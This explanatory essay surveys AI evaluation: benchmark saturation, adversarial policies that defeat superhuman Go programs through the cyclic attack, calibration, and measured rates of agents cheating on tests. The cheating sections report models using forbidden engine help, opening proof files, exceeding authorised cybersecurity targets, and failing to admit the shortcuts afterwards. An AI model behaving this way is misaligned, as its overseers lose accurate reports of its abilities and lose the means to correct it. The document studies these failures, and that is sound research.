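The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and again after Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI. In ARC Prize's view, Astra made real progress towards generalisation, but the test has a narrow format, and its games have definite goals and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike much of life outside the test.

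Once a player has discovered the rules, each of these games is bounded in the same sense as chess. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that a language model can quickly learn unfamiliar bounded games. AlphaZero cannot do this because its method needs millions of games, and the test would have stopped it after five times as many actions as a human takes. The result is weaker evidence about open-ended tasks such as planning a wedding.

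The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is also a lower standard than "superhuman" is in chess. GPT-6 Astra beat the median untrained person playing a game for the first time, while Stockfish beats people who have studied chess since childhood. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and about 1996 on the engine-anchored chess ranking in the same month. These scores are consistent because most untrained people would lose to a chess player rated 1996. A fairer comparison with chess would let people practise an ARC-AGI-3 game for years before competing with Astra.

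### Saturation and the choice of tests

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Two of them are Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6.2, which scored 100%. Anyone who looked only at ARC-AGI-1 would think these two models were equally capable.

ARC-AGI-1 remained useful for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 16 months before GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before Astra reached 99.9%. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only applying known ones.

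Replacing tests regularly doesn't fully solve contamination. ARC Prize watches the gap between each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check works only if ARC Prize knows which set is harder. In its April paper, ARC Prize describes the public games of ARC-AGI-3 as easier than the private ones, but in its testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores were 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper.

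Even sound tests can rank models in different orders. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%, but was 22 points behind it on ARC-AGI-3. Changing the harness can also change the order on a single test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trailed it by two in the harness that retains the models' reasoning.

An index that averages several tests can rank models differently depending on which tests it includes. OpenAI's release announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave scores for it and Claude Fable 5.1 on five of the tests listed earlier. Astra leads by 71.4 to 66.1 on the average of all five, but Fable leads by 79.4 to 76.6 on the average of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which both ask difficult academic questions. Neither choice of tests is obviously wrong. The shorter index is better for somebody who wants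 answers to academic questions, while somebody who wants to automate business processes would do better to ignore both averages and look only at the test of that work.

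## How superhuman Go programs can be beaten

Benchmark scores and Elo ratings are averages over the tasks or opponents in a test, so they measure average-case performance, which is how well a system does against usual opponents or inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does against opponents or inputs chosen to defeat it. Researchers have measured both for the same Go programs and found that worst-case performance is far worse.

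### Liberties, eyes and KataGo

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

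An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can play there only if the stone takes the group's last liberty, so they can capture a group with one eye after filling its outside liberties. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that can't avoid capture dead. If two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other.

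KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search. According to KataGo's website, volunteers' computers have generated more than 95 million training games since November 2020. KataGo measures search in visits per move, which are similar to AlphaZero's simulations. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

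### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat a version of KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games, and trained only on its own moves. The result is an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent fail rather than to play well in general.

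The adversary also used tree search, but it searched for the best move only on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it took a move from KataGo's network, so it planned for what KataGo would probably do, even where a better defence existed. This required a copy of KataGo that could evaluate any position, though the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against the full program. The team therefore began by training it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to the latest one with increasing amounts of search. Training took about 2,200 GPU-days, just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

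| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

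The adversary wins by a method now known as the cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring and wins the game.

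Wu offered a partial explanation in a comment on the 2023 online post *Go has been un-solved*. He suggested that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, a shortcut that would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. On a ring of stones, the count could go all the way round and include the same liberties twice. He was a little over 70% confident that something like this was happening.

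In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives a similar example involving eyes. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that forms a loop, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it once someone explains it.

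The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should win almost no games against them.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

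### What this does to a ranking

A ranking implies that strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. KataGo, the adversary and amateurs break this rule, because the adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo usually beats amateurs, and most amateurs can beat the adversary.

Suppose that KataGo beats a certain amateur in 99% of games and the amateur beats the adversary in 90%. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 points, and KataGo's 99% win rate against the amateur to a lead of 798. The adversary should therefore be rated 1,421 points above the amateur and lose to them about once in 3,600 games, but in this example it loses nine games out of ten.

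If each pair played 1,000 games, the adversary would score 1,073 points, KataGo 1,017 and the amateur 910. The best-fitting Elo ratings would be within about 40 points of one another and would predict nearly even matches, though all three are one-sided. The order also depends on who takes part, and with a hundred such amateurs in the pool, KataGo would be far ahead and the adversary last.

Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues had given some reason to expect that strong players would not form such loops. It argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. That may still be true among players who are all trying to play well. KataGo's developers use a variety of networks in their rating games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these are all KataGo networks, so the ratings can't reflect this weakness.

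### The earlier attack and the scoring objection

The team's first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules used in these tests, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, apparently because it evaluated the game as won. The adversary then passed too and won on points, because the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

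This adversary needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched with just eight visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games. It won 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, which takes far more computation.

Passing was a real mistake under the scoring rules used, although two people would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them before counting, and given KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as part of its input, and had its optional features for human-style play switched off. But a mistake about when to stop playing is weak evidence of how well KataGo understands the rest of the game.

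This weakness was also easy to correct. The team changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The correction created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever plays first loses stones, so a player needs to be able to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

The cyclic attack came from repeating the training against this corrected version. It doesn't depend on passing or on how the game is scored, because KataGo loses stones it could have saved.

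### Three defences

Beginners can quickly learn to avoid the cyclic attack, but KataGo could still be beaten after training against it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games even against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move.

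In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached about the level of top human players.

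| Defence | Version and attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions | December 2023, cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions | December 2023, gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions | May 2024, cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
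| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In a different attack, called the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one in return. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, and a group that KataGo had killed comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

All the successful attacks on the other two defences were cyclic. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained to beat. But it could still lose to a ring of a different size, or one with different stones inside it. A person would find these variations about equally easy to handle.

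The transformer result makes it less likely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore these positions. At 512 visits, their transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, which is an improvement on the undefended program. Defending against any one fixed attack also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could produce many different attacks with less computation.

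### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The attack rates in the table are from 2024 or earlier, and KataGo has changed since then. Strong new networks appeared on its website in March and April 2026. In Lantz's *Go Lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse says users look for positions that KataGo misreads and report them for use in its training. Wu tells Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong.

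He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in how many other groups are involved. There are too many combinations to cover with examples, so the network will get at least one position wrong.

KataGo has also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It gives no results for cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, so the new design alone is no reason to think the problem is solved.

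### From a high average to reliability

KataGo has weaknesses that opponents can exploit, even though it beats the best humans by a wide margin. Many people would expect it to play well against anyone, because strong opponents would have found any serious gap in its understanding. KataGo also faced an opponent of its own strength in every self-play training game, which should have corrected its worst mistakes.

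The claim about KataGo's margin over humans is correct. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match, but he started with two extra stones, worth about 18.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with this advantage. Morse adds that KataGo played without its special mode for handicap games and without computing during Shin's turns. Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win with the cyclic attack, whereas Shin, playing more or less normally, needed a two-stone advantage.

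Opponents don't always find a program's serious weaknesses. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A high average score doesn't rule out such a weakness either. If one opponent in 10,000 used the cyclic attack and always won, KataGo's average score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. Its developers have run about two million rating games. Even if a single network had played all of them, chance alone would typically shift its score by about 0.035 percentage points, so the effect of the attack would be too small to detect.

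Self-play doesn't correct this weakness, because both players share it. If neither copy of KataGo knows how to attack a ring of stones, building one carries no penalty, so training doesn't discourage it. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of Go. Wang and colleagues suggest methods that may be more robust, such as training against a varied population of opponents or using the regret-based methods developed for poker, though the latter are hard to apply to games as large as Go.

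Superhuman play doesn't imply that a Go program is robust to attack. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since an attacker can only make legal moves and the program trains against an opponent that is always trying to win.

### How far the attacks matter in practice

Limiting access to a Go program makes an attack harder to discover, but it does not prevent players from using one that is already known. Finding the attack on KataGo took a great many games against a copy of the program, an opportunity most opponents don't have and one that a developer can limit further by keeping a program private. But Pelrine needed no access to KataGo's network during a game, and players have beaten FineArt, which is not publicly available, with an attack developed on KataGo. Later attacks also required less computation. The new adversary in Tseng and colleagues' tests used less than 5% of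 the computation used to train the version of KataGo it beat.

Both teams found that more search helps, but it doesn't remove the weakness. If KataGo's network rates a ring as almost certainly safe, the search will use few visits to look for ways to save it. With enough visits the search will sometimes find the danger, which is consistent with the gradual fall in the adversary's win rate. But against the May 2024 version, an attacker still won more than half of its games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the number that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

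Ordinary opponents almost never create the positions these attacks rely on, so someone who uses KataGo to study normal games can trust its advice nearly all the time. Average performance is a good guide when nobody is choosing positions to make the program fail. But opponents who once played normally may start looking for weaknesses. After the attack became public, players on Go servers found new cyclic positions of their own. Prize money can also give players a good reason to look. Shin received a bonus of 50 million won (about $36,000) for each win.

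### Evidence on chess engines

Wang and colleagues tested only Go programs. They acknowledge that these may be unusually vulnerable and recommend trying the attack on other games. The evidence about chess engines mostly measures average performance. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Like KataGo's rating games, a match between two versions of the same engine can't reveal a weakness that both versions share.

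In puzzles, Leela Chess Zero's search nearly always finds the correct sacrifices that its network alone would reject. This is only indirect evidence of how Leela would do against an opponent trained to defeat its search, because the puzzles didn't come from such an opponent.

Stockfish may be harder to attack in this way. Its search examines far more positions than KataGo's and doesn't depend on a network to suggest moves, so it is less likely to miss a capture a few moves ahead. It could still misjudge a position if the danger lies further ahead than it searches. Training an adversary against a fixed copy of Stockfish, with the same access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo, would be a better test. Even if that adversary failed, a longer or different attack might succeed.

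## When a language model's answers can be trusted

A club player can rely on a move Stockfish suggests in an ordinary position without understanding why it is best, because the engine has played well in many similar positions. Someone who asks a language model whether a contract is valid has less evidence that the answer is right. They have more reason to trust it if the model has a good record on similar questions, if it is well calibrated, so that its confidence shows which answers to doubt, or if it did the task they meant without taking a shortcut. If they can check the answer themselves, it hardly matters how the model reached it.

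### A record on similar tasks

If a system has succeeded in all of n trials, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. After 300 successes, for example, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of succeeding 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

This reasoning holds only if the next task is like the earlier ones. In chess that is usually easy to judge, since the rules and the aim never change and a player can see whether a position is ordinary. The attacks on the Go program KataGo worked by creating unusual positions. It is much harder to judge which of a language model's tasks are alike. Pleiss and colleagues found that models made far more illegal moves in strange chess positions than in familiar ones, although the rules were the same. Likewise, a long run of correct answers about English contracts may be weak evidence that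 a model will answer correctly about Scottish ones.

Each new version of a system also needs its own track record. Stockfish's developers can test each version by playing it against the last one, but no company can test a new language model on every task its customers have. A new model may be worse at one task while better at most others, as happened with chess in OpenAI's models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

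### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer, about 80 of the answers should be right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |

A perfectly calibrated model answers 76 of 100 questions correctly. A second model also gets 76 right but states 95% confidence every time, so it is overconfident by 19 percentage points. Someone who accepts only answers given with 95% confidence would get 2 errors in 40 answers from the first model and 24 in 100 from the second.

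The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.153 and the second 0.219. A third model that gets 76 right and assigns 76% to every answer would score 0.182. It is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

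The squared error that AlphaZero's training reduces is almost the same measure. It is smallest when the prediction equals the average result of similar positions, so training pushes the network towards calibration, but only on positions that come up in self-play. KataGo learned in a similar way and still predicted a 99% chance of winning in games it was about to lose to the cyclic attack.

### Why language models guess

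In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers, such as invented birthdays, to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts valid answers from invalid ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also produce false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should invent at least 20% of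 the birthdays it gives. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, and about 64 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

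They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

for an answer, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). The model that admits ignorance still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 64 − 108, or −44.

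A guess can't lower a score when wrong answers aren't penalized, but it is less clear how much of today's overconfidence this explains, since developers don't publish how closely they tune their models to such tests. Developers also run tests that count false statements. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, reports a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test seems to cover only false claims about what the model itself can do.

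A chess engine doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it has to make some move and so should always play its best guess.

### Calibration in 2026

The models of 2026 differ widely in calibration. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. On one version of the test, it gave 123 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.5%. At that confidence, about two should have been wrong, but about 21 were. The gap was similar when the evidence the model needed was buried. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated on the easier version and mildly overconfident on the harder one.

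*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.117 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, and 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A model that claimed 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, so Flash-Lite did worse than it would have by always claiming 50%. It also did worse than Google's previous generation of models, which shows that newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Within each generation, the larger model did better. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, the strong models were underconfident. They usually stated 25%, the test's figure for "I don't know", although their guesses were right far more often than that.

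A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and measured the average difference between their confidence and accuracy. Gemini 3 had the second-best results on the task but an average calibration error of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.13 but was right only 41% of the time. For someone who accepts only a model's most confident answers, the error at the highest confidence level matters most. That error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, although the two models had the same overall error.

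Reliable confidence would be especially valuable on questions nobody has answered yet. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. In pairs of one conjecture the model settled and one it didn't, it had given the settled one the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A mathematician could therefore use the probabilities to decide which problems to give the model first. But this measure depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if every probability were 20 points too high.

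### Doing the task as it was meant

Stockfish can't cheat, because it can only return legal moves and evaluations, and it searches for the result its user wants. A language model working as an agent can run programs and open files, which gives it other ways to reach a result. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

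Chess is one of the tasks in which agents cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, each with an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent had to win a game of chess or Go against another model from a favourable position. The agent could discover a way to get help from an engine, and any attempt to use that help counted as cheating. In the mathematical tasks, the agent had to prove an open conjecture by itself, and cheating meant opening a file that supposedly contained a proof.

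| Agent | Chess and Go | Mathematical research | Software engineering | Average of ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 62% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 92% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 95% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 52% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 98% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% | 15% | 78% |

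DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in two thirds of the software tasks, while GPT-6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. A model's good conduct in one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well in another.

Some of the cheating at chess may have come from a misunderstanding. An earlier version of the chess test told agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to ask agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players", and cheating rates fell sharply. An agent could reasonably have taken the first instruction to mean that any method was allowed.

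Misunderstanding can't explain all of the cheating, though. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduced cheating but did not end it. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next step. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than their successors on the same tasks. The older models noticed fewer opportunities to cheat and used fewer of those they noticed.

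AISI found that every model it examined cheated on its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs for each model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal the cheating, because they didn't always admit it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. This may become a greater problem, because OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring.

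The newest models do better in a comparison that the security company Gray Swan (2026) published on 1 December. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 tests, one of which measures how often agents find a way to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also does private testing for AI companies.

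Even a cheating rate of 0.8% may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

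These rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra cheated at an average rate of 47% in *CheatBench*, but Gray Swan puts its rate below 10%. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond the authorised target when it faced a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did 48% of the time. All three results may be accurate. As Phan and colleagues point out, a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the testers planted.

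Cheating also weakens a model's record, because a model that passes a test by a shortcut has not shown the ability the test was meant to measure. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

People can sometimes show that two of a superhuman chess engine's evaluations can't both be right, even though they can't check each evaluation on its own because nobody knows the right one for most positions.

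The simplest case is a mirrored position, made by flipping the board top to bottom, swapping the colors of the pieces, and changing whose turn it is. A white knight on f3 becomes a black knight on f6, for example. A beginner can see that the player to move has exactly the same chances as before, so an engine that rates those chances differently in the two positions must be wrong about at least one of them.

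In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this check and three similar ones to Leela Chess Zero. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation, and neither should playing the move the engine ranks best. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which it gave on the same −1 to 1 scale as AlphaZero's value output.

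| Check | Positions tested | Evaluations more than 0.1 apart | More than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |
| Only one legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |

A difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. Leela made errors that large in only 0.03% of the 400,000 positions, but that is still about 120 positions. In one, from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. When Leela evaluated the position after that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to checkmate.

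With eight times as much search, the number of failures fell to between a third and a seventh of what it had been. A program that deliberately looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed each kind of check on some positions.

These checks can prove that an engine has made an error but can't show which evaluation is wrong. Passing them proves very little, because an engine that rated every position exactly equal would pass all four. An engine that misjudged a position and its mirror image in the same way would pass the first check.

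The same method works on language models, including on questions about future events. If a model gives event A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 40% if A happens, those answers imply a 20% chance that both happen. If it also gives B a probability of 30%, and A a probability of 90% if B happens, those answers imply a 27% chance. Fluri and colleagues counted a mismatch of this size as a strong violation, and found one in GPT-4's answers to 59% of such questions. On 11% of questions about an event and its opposite, GPT-4's two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

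GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and newer models are probably more consistent, but a second result may be less dated. When GPT-4 was told to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%. The rise was only about five questions, so it may be chance. Still, there was no sign that doing better on one check made the model more consistent in general.

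### Advisers who may be lying

People usually want reasons as well as answers, and a dishonest adviser can give convincing reasons for a bad move. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, set up chess games to test how well a player could cope with such advice. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which Alex A played Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com, with help from three advisers, one honest and two deceptive. Another person assigned these roles at random and told the advisers privately.

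The games model a problem with advanced AI. Someone who asks a much more capable system for advice may be unable to follow its reasoning well enough to tell whether the advice is good.

When two of a chess player's three advisers are dishonest, a majority vote doesn't help, but the player's own skill gives some protection. If an adviser promises that a move wins a bishop in two turns, even a weak player can check the opponent's possible replies. A dishonest adviser therefore has to recommend moves whose drawbacks lie further ahead than the player can see, and probably has to give good advice much of the time to be believed. The player can also notice whose earlier suggestions worked out, which isn't possible for someone who needs advice on a single decision, such as whether to have an operation.

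One game can't show how often a player in this situation would identify the honest adviser. The advisers were also human, so their advantage over the player was much smaller than Stockfish's would have been.

### Teaching people what AlphaZero learned

Another approach is to improve the skill of the person judging the answers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach ideas that AlphaZero had found on its own to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

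To find such ideas, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that was higher all along the chosen line. They then tested whether examples of the idea helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the final version. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they kept only ideas that fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

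Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas in words. Together the four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results got better for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

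In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move by Black, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later.

The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect odd moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they present the result only as a proof of concept.

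The study is also a limited ground for trust because it counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The scores therefore show that experts can learn to agree with AlphaZero, but not that AlphaZero was right. The grandmasters' comments are some independent evidence that it was, since they could follow its lines and found many of its ideas clever, which few other people could have judged.

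### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers can be checked without an expert. If a chess engine outputs a forced checkmate in three moves, a patient beginner can confirm it by going through the opponent's replies. With 30 possible replies at each of two turns, there are 900 lines to check. A short program that contains only the rules of chess could check them immediately. There is no such check for an evaluation that White is slightly better.

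A proof in a language such as Lean can be checked step by step, like the forced checkmate. Each step has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a small set of rules. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, makes the final check by applying these rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if a model found the proof by luck or after a thousand failures. People still have to trust the kernel, but they can inspect it and run the same proof through another checker written by different programmers.

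This makes proof checking unusually resistant to the kinds of cheating in *CheatBench*. A copied proof is still valid, so a model that copied one would mislead people about its ability but not about the theorem. A model could leave a gap in the proof or add a convenient axiom, but Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on.

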